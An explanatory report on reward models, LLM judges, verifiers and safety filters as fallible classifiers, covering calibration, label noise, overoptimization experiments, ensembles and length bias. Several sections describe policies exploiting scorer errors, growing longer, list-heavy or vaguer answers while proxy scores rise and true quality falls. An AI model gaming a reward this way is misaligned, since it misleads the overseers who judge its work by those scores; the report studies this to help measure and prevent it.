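# Classifier failures in reward models, LLM judges and safety filters

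## Reward models, judges and safety filters as classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort emails into spam and not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have labeled. Researchers have studied classifier failures for decades, and the common ones have names, standard measurements and partial remedies.

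Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude depend on classifiers. A company training a language model needs an automatic way to tell good answers from bad ones, because training can involve millions of answers, too many for people to read. It also needs a way to catch harmful requests. So it builds or borrows other models to grade text. In this report, a "scorer" is any model that grades or labels text for training or filtering, and the "policy" is the language model in training, whose outputs the scorer grades. If scorers are classifiers, they should have the known failures of classifiers, and a policy trained on a faulty scorer may pick up the fault.

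### What each scorer takes in and puts out

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, which is higher for better responses. Engineers usually build one from an existing language model. In the usual construction, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small extra layer turns the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. The training data are preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Comparisons are popular because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

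An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares responses. It reads written instructions, the user's question and usually two responses, then writes a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Many judges are only prompted, though some developers train models for the job. A well-known judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, reprinted by Lambert, instructs the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway a verdict without bearing on quality. Judges also supply labels for training other scorers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two responses according to written principles, and its choices can then be used to train a reward model.

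A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. It may be an ordinary program that compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs code against tests, or it may be a trained model. A trained verifier learns from solutions labeled 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and outputs the probability that a solution is correct, often at every token. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still counts as correct. Developers who care about the reasoning can instead train a process reward model on labels for each step, which cost more to collect.

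A safety classifier reads a prompt, a response or both and labels the text allowed or disallowed, sometimes adding a category such as weapons or self-harm. It normally computes a probability that the text is disallowed, and the developer picks the threshold above which the text gets that label. Like a spam filter, it is trained on examples that people or other models have labeled. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. For a verifier, a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

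Safety classifiers, trained verifiers and judges that answer A or B are plainly classifiers. But a reward model outputs a score on an unbounded scale, so showing how it relates to classification takes some algebra.

### Reward modeling as logistic regression

A preference label records which of two responses won, while the reward model has to give each response a number of its own. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

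P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 0.73, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

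Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In practice this means minimizing, on average over all the preference pairs, the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For the pair above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. That probability is 0.27 if the labeler chose A and 0.73 if the labeler chose B. Labels that the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, whether the model or the labeler was wrong.

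This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through σ. A reward model's final layer computes the same kind of weighted sum from the list of numbers that represents a prompt and a response in the network (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B). If φ is that list and η the weights, the score is r = η·φ, and the difference between two scores is η·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Fitting the weights is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In practice, training usually adjusts the network beneath the final layer too, which changes the features but not the loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues,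 2025) formulates the whole problem as binary classification, where the input is a pair, the label is +1 or −1, and swapping the two responses flips the label.

Features matter more in reward modeling than in older uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had gone through more than 1.7 million comparisons. That is enough data to estimate each language model's score directly, the way one would for sports teams. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, and the responses the policy will later write appear in none, so the reward model has to predict their scores from features. The loss does not distinguish features that make a response better from features that merely tend to accompany the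 winner.

Sun and colleagues also state what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases toward two responses follows the same bell-shaped distribution, centered on zero, for every pair of responses. Disagreements then cancel out given enough annotators. But if most annotators share a preference, such as for confident phrasing, the model has no separate term for it, so confident phrasing raises a response's fitted score as if it were quality.

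### Four ways a classifier fails

The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that the model orders the same way as the labels. This corresponds to plain accuracy in other classifiers, and a reward model can score well on it while having any of the four classic failures.

A classifier is miscalibrated when its predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. They compared a five-layer image network of 1990s design with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They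 suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this happens because once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. The Bradley-Terry loss also keeps falling after a pair is correctly ordered, from 0.31 at a score difference of 1 to 0.05 at a difference of 3.

The common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a reward model orders 100 preference pairs with probability 0.9 and gets 70 right, and orders another 100 with probability 0.6 and gets 58 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.02. Each bin holds half the pairs, so

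ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

Ranking accuracy is 128 out of 200, or 64%, which doesn't reveal the miscalibration in the first bin. Guo and colleagues found that a very simple fix, temperature scaling, often works best. It divides all the raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. In this example, a constant of 2.6 turns the 0.9 predictions into 0.70 and the 0.6 predictions into 0.54, and lowers the ECE to about 0.02. Ranking accuracy stays at 64% because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

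Whether miscalibration does harm therefore depends on how the scores are used. Picking the best of several responses depends only on the order of the scores, but filtering at a fixed threshold or sending uncertain cases to a human requires probabilities that match actual frequencies.

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. The textbook example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds in the training set against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained on this set averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images,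 weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Training accuracy did not reveal this weakness because the network had fitted every combination perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group to between 84% and 86% by training for that group's performance while limiting how closely the network fitted its data. Average accuracy fell by a few points or less. But their method needs someone to identify the spurious feature and label the training examples by it. This was easy for bird pictures they had made themselves. The developer of a reward model that scores essays, code and medical advice can guess at some spurious features, such as length, but will not think of others.

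Label noise means labels that differ from what a careful, correct labeler would give. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the Waterbirds dataset counts three species of landbird as waterbirds. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated how common such mistakes are in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers looked at each flagged example. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this standard, an average of 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, 2,916 of 50,000 were wrong, or almost 6%. These are lower bounds, because nobody rechecked the labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged.

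Most of those errors were systematic rather than random. An error is systematic if, among responses of the same true quality, it depends on some other property of the response, and random if it does not. A tired annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes random errors. Nishimori and colleagues describe an annotator who makes systematic ones by always favoring answers from GPT-4 over answers from an older model, regardless of quality. The difference matters for scorers because a classifier can learn systematic errors as a rule, whereas random errors mostly make the correct pattern harder to learn. Among mislabeled ImageNet images, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often.

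A subgroup error gap is a difference in error rates between groups of people, dialects, languages or subjects. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Existing test sets could easily hide this gap because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned, 79.6% in one standard set and 86.2% in another.

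The gap between groups can also appear in only one type of error. British police use a face-matching program to search about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports that when the right person was in the database, the program returned the match in over 99% of searches. But the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, Quinn reported in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this gap, and the same is true for a safety filter that catches most harmful text but wrongly flags one group's harmless text far more often than another's.

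The four failures overlap. If annotators systematically mark down a dialect, the result is label noise in the data, a spurious feature in the trained scorer and a subgroup error gap for people who write in that dialect. Distinguishing the failures is still useful because their remedies differ. For example, rescaling the scores fixes miscalibration but does not correct wrong labels.

### How developers use scorers

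The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the scorer grades them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with fresh responses. Since the scorer is imperfect, developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting distribution. Training then maximizes

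average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, averaged over the policy's own responses. If a response becomes ten times likelier, its logarithm rises by log 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, this subtracts 0.23, so the change helps only if it gains more than 0.23 in score. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model. The scale of the scores matters here as well as their order, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

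Many systems that train on verifiable problems, such as mathematics, use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate the expected score of a response. GRPO instead compares answers to the same question. The policy generates several answers to each question (64 in the original work), and the scorer grades them all. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

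Suppose a verifier grades eight answers, giving 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. If it accepts two, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If it accepts only one, that answer gets +2.65. A false positive on a hard question, where every other answer fails, is therefore reinforced more strongly than a false positive among many correct answers. If all eight get the same grade, every normalized score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for questions that are much too easy or much too hard.

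Best-of-n uses a scorer without changing the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the scorer grades them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method is simple and works with almost any model. Developers can also train the policy on the selected responses, which gives the selection a lasting effect on the policy.

Before training, a scorer filters a large collection of text, removing whatever it labels as harmful or low-quality, and the policy learns from the rest. Harmful documents that the scorer misses stay in the training data. If the harmless documents it wrongly removes share a dialect or subject, the training data contains too little of that dialect or subject.

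A safety classifier works while people are using the finished model, scoring each prompt or response and blocking those above a threshold. Blocking leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so a mistake affects the user directly, such as when a student with an innocent question gets a refusal or a dangerous answer gets through. False positives can outnumber correct flags even when the error rate is small. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags are mistakes.

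### Why training on a scorer is different

An ordinary classifier's answers do not affect the inputs it receives. When a scorer is used to train a policy, its answers do affect its inputs, because the algorithm makes the policy produce more of whatever scored well, including responses that scored well by mistake. The inputs therefore drift toward the scorer's errors, even if no one intends it. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one kind of bad response, which the starting policy writes once in a hundred times. On a test set of ordinary responses, the flaw affects about one pair in fifty and barely lowers ranking accuracy. But best-of-n with n = 100, which samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, will return that kind of response for 63% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can go further, since each rewarded instance makes the next one more likely. Liu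 and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy on preference pairs is not enough to guarantee good results from training; the scorer also has to be reliable on the responses that optimization favors, many of which were rare or absent when people collected the labels. When it is not, the score can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. *DeepSeekMath* tried to counter this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's newest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in.

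## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Overoptimization is hard to observe in ordinary training. A developer can watch a reward model's score rise, but measuring real quality along the way means paying people to read thousands of responses. Researchers have therefore used a second, larger reward model in place of the people. They treat its score as the "true" reward, which they can compute for any response without human readers.

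### How training amplifies a scoring error

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the starting model, π(y) its probability under the policy, and r(y) its score. The KL-penalized objective given earlier then becomes

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The score r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), so both terms in the bracket fit under one logarithm. Now define

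π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best possible policy. Ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results.

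A scoring error therefore has an exponential effect on the odds of a response. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's responses end with a cheerful closing line, which has nothing to do with quality, and that the reward model scores these responses 0.5 too high. The starting odds of the closing line are 1 to 9. Training multiplies these odds by e^(0.5/β), and everything else in the score cancels out. At β = 0.5 the factor is 2.7, so the odds become 2.7 to 9 and the share of responses with the closing line rises to about 23%. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148, and the share rises to about 94%.

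The flaw would again barely lower ranking accuracy. The bonus affects only the 18% of pairs in which exactly one response has the closing line, and when the two responses are equally good, it raises the predicted preference for the one with that line from 50% to only 62%.

If the closing line is harmless, the model picks up an odd habit but its responses get no worse. If the line instead lowers a response's true reward by 0.3 while the reward model still adds 0.5, the spread of the habit lowers the average true reward by 0.04 at β = 0.5 and by 0.25 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result: the gap between training on the true reward and training on a faulty one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

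These percentages describe the ideal policy under the objective and are not forecasts for real algorithms, which fall short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, on a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL. PPO, GRPO and DPO (a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs) stayed well below it.

### A large reward model in place of people

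Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI ran the founding experiment, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both the small model's score and the gold score. A later experiment with LLM judges reuses this design.

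The small model's score kept climbing. The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL between the policy and its starting point, two simple curves fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b is unrelated to the penalty strength β. Roughly, a measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and b measures how fast errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b, so halving b doubles the largest gain that best-of-n can get from that reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where KL is about 6. The formula also predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, where KL is about 10.

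One sample prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Individual questions are noisier than the averages, but the gold model is also fallible, as its score for the pothole answer shows.

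Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same across sizes, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while four times as many distinct comparisons helped a lot. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

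Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Their hypothetical example is length, the best-known spurious feature. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If the score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each gain in score is divided between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of each gain is an increase in true reward, so the true reward grows more slowly than the score but never declines.

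At any given KL, the KL penalty raised the small model's score but not the gold reward. The penalty thus worked like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Collecting new labels during training looks more promising. Their formula predicts that retraining the reward model k times along the way adds b × d × log k to the gold reward, assuming that a and b stay the same in each round, but they did not test this prediction.

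The design deliberately excludes annotator error. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas human annotators sometimes prefer a response that only looks good. Overoptimization against a reward model trained on human labels could therefore be worse than these curves show.

### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the achievable gain in true reward grows like

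√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of preference pairs and K is the KL that the policy may spend.

If the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, a gain of about σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model the data contain no information about any others. The data therefore support a gain of at most about σ√(2 log 2M), however far the policy moves, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Adding data raises this limit very slowly, since doubling it requires raising M to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

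Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. The number of training comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The evidence for the square root is weaker, since log M alone explained 99.0%. √(log M) fit clearly better than log M only for the two larger reward models.

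A repeat of the experiment used noisy labels, drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels. The slow logarithmic growth remained, with a slightly looser fit of about 95% to 96%. This is encouraging for random errors, which are easier to handle than systematic ones. The flips depended only on the difference in true reward, so they fell mostly on close pairs and did not systematically favor any style or topic.

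The study confirms the older finding that gains grow with the square root of KL until the scorer's errors dominate, and it also describes the role of data. It used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses by the exp(score/β) formula, without training any policies, so whether the data law holds for PPO or GRPO is still unknown.

### Why ranking accuracy predicts training results poorly

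Several reports show that ranking accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. *R-Align* (2026) compares two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but with RRM-32B its performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

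*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that very low scores on it predicted poor PPO results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all, typically because the reward model and the policy had been built from different starting models.

Part of the reason is that accuracy ignores the size of an error. A reward model that overrates a bad response by 0.1 and one that overrates it by 3 may both put the same pair in the wrong order, which counts as one error for each. At β = 0.5, ideal training multiplies the bad response's probability by an extra factor of about 1.2 with the first model and about 400 with the second.

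Reward models also fail partly because the policy drifts toward unfamiliar responses. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google pretrained five language models at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each into five reward models, again varying only the seed. On held-out pairs of summaries, the 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. Preference data evidently leave a lot undetermined about how a reward model will score unfamiliar text.

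### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also treats all misordered pairs as equally bad, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that they aren't. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case, each training step changes a response's logit (the raw number that the policy converts into a probability) in proportion to

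probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

Errors on responses that score below the average are mostly harmless. If a bad response deserves −1 and gets −0.5 while the average is 0, training makes it less likely either way. The exception is when the underrated response is the best one available. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never writes are also harmless, because their low probability keeps the training updates small. But the required rarity grows exponentially with training time, so a flaw in one response out of a hundred would not normally be rare enough.

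The most harmful error is giving a bad response the top score. But a score somewhat above average can also do harm if the bad response is common. Training can then move toward that response and get stuck there for a long time, even though a better response has a higher score.

An error in the reward can also help training. In simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best response and 30% for the mediocre one, the average reward is −0.44. The push on each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains 26 times faster and soon crowds out the best one. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average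 drops to −0.98 and only the best response is above it, so training favors that response from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved this way can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. The proof uses a much simplified policy in which learning about one response does not affect the others. When the best response and the mediocre one share features, progress toward one can help the other, and the trap may disappear.

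The same effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formatting rules. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each rule a response followed, and another gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model already followed one rule much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy rule, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two rules started out about equally hard, both versions tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded.

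The theory suggests a better way to test reward models, which Shang and colleagues call harm-aware accuracy. A misordered pair does not count as a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make that response more probable. For example, if the average is 1.0, the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.6, the pair is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy.

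The researchers tested harm-aware accuracy on 13 reward models and four policies, using another reward model to measure the true reward. For each policy, they computed the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the improvement they produced, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to pairs of responses that the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help. Test pairs from RewardBench 2 were much less informative than pairs from the policy's own training prompts. For now, training a policy with a reward model seems to be the only dependable way to find out how good the resulting policy will be.

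### When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model

So far, each response has had one true reward that a good enough reward model could learn, but human preferences need not fit a single reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three equal-sized groups of people judging three responses, A, B and C. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Over the whole population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times out of three. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, though nobody has circular preferences.

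A Bradley-Terry reward model still assigns scores, but they depend on the comparisons it is trained on. Suppose the policy that supplies the training pairs generates A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. Most comparisons then involve A, and the best-fitting scores, even with unlimited data, are 0.48 for B, 0 for A and −0.48 for C. If the policy generates C 80% of the time instead, the scores are 0.48 for A, 0 for C and −0.48 for B. B goes from best to worst although the preferences have not changed. When preferences do obey the Bradley-Terry model, one set of scores fits every pair, so this problem does not arise.

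Retraining the reward model on fresh responses helps with unfamiliar text, but it can't produce a stable ranking in a case like this. A policy trained on the first set of scores would write mostly B. A reward model fitted to that policy's responses would rank C first, the next would rank A first, and the cycle would repeat.

Munos and colleagues suggest training a model that takes in both responses and predicts which one people prefer. Its correct output for a pair doesn't depend on how often the pair appears in the data. They then train the policy so that no other policy's responses can beat its own more than half the time, which in this example means writing A, B and C equally often. The drawback is that this method has no single number that can be called the true reward.

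### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. In the example of the cheerful closing line, suppose only one of five reward models gives the bonus of 0.5. The average bonus is then 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the closing line appears in 23% of responses instead of 94%. If all five models give the bonus, the average is still 0.5 and the share stays at 94%.

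Eisenstein and colleagues tested such ensembles of their reward models. They used best-of-n to choose summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare these with the starting policy's summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models that shared one pretraining run won 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with separate pretraining runs won 90%. Ensembles with separate pretraining runs also did best in reinforcement learning, where they led to overoptimization least often.

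But some habits persisted with every ensemble. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training a summarizer for quality doubled the length of its summaries. Training one for factual accuracy made the summaries shorter and removed their numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. In each case, all five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with the habit.

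A formula shows how much shared error costs. If J scorers have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If each scorer's error has variance σ², the average error of five scorers has variance 0.2σ² when their errors are uncorrelated. With a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding scorers cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four.

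Another experiment tested ensembles on grade-school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Using the average score from five scorers to pick an answer gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single scorer. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement, did no better than averaging.

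Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement within an ensemble doesn't show that its scores are right, though developers sometimes treat agreement as reassurance and disagreement as a warning sign. Adding the same error to every score leaves the disagreement unchanged, so the scores alone can't distinguish a good response from one that every scorer overrates. Finding the error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a check against known answers.

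## Reward models that prefer longer answers

Length is the best-known spurious feature in reward models. It is easy to measure, and policies often write longer answers after reinforcement learning. Early work mostly dismissed the extra length as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

### How much of the reward came from length

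"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" trained policies based on LLaMA 7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains questions with answers that people compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model was instructed to write both good and bad replies. PPO lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

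Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other effects by sorting responses into 20-token buckets and comparing the average score in each bucket before and after training. If training only replaces short answers with long ones, the overall average can rise a lot while the average within each bucket stays the same. On WebGPT, the score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting policy's answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

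The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the WebGPT policy wrote such long answers after training that few length buckets contained many answers from both before and after. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answer lengths before and after training were closer, and 15% of the gain came from something other than length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

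reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

A length-based formula gives the highest reward to responses of exactly L tokens, where L is set separately for each dataset (156 for WebGPT). A panel of LLM judges compared the trained policies' answers with the starting policy's. Policies trained on the formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

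The judges' own preference for longer answers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time, although those answers averaged 141 tokens and the formula-trained policy's averaged 118. Removing the KL penalty also made the formula work less well, even though answers on WebGPT and RLCD got longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, which the starting model rarely writes, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

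The labels favored length only mildly. Always picking the longer answer agreed with them 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The reward models learned little from most training pairs, giving both responses nearly the same score. Their confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter one had won. The scores apparently favored length more strongly than the labels did because length was the easiest pattern to learn.

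Balancing the preference data helped in one setting out of three. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.09, and the policy trained with the resulting reward model gave answers of 148 tokens that beat the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

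### When longer answers are better

People may be right to prefer longer answers, since these can contain more information. Singhal and colleagues accept this. Their bucket analysis measures how much of the gain in score came with added length, but not how much of the added length was worthless. The Stack result suggests that some of it was worthless, at least according to LLM judges.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition of a spurious feature more precise and testable by requiring that a response's true quality not depend on the feature once the prompt and the response's other features are fixed. Length is therefore spurious to the extent that it affects the score while the information in the answer stays the same.

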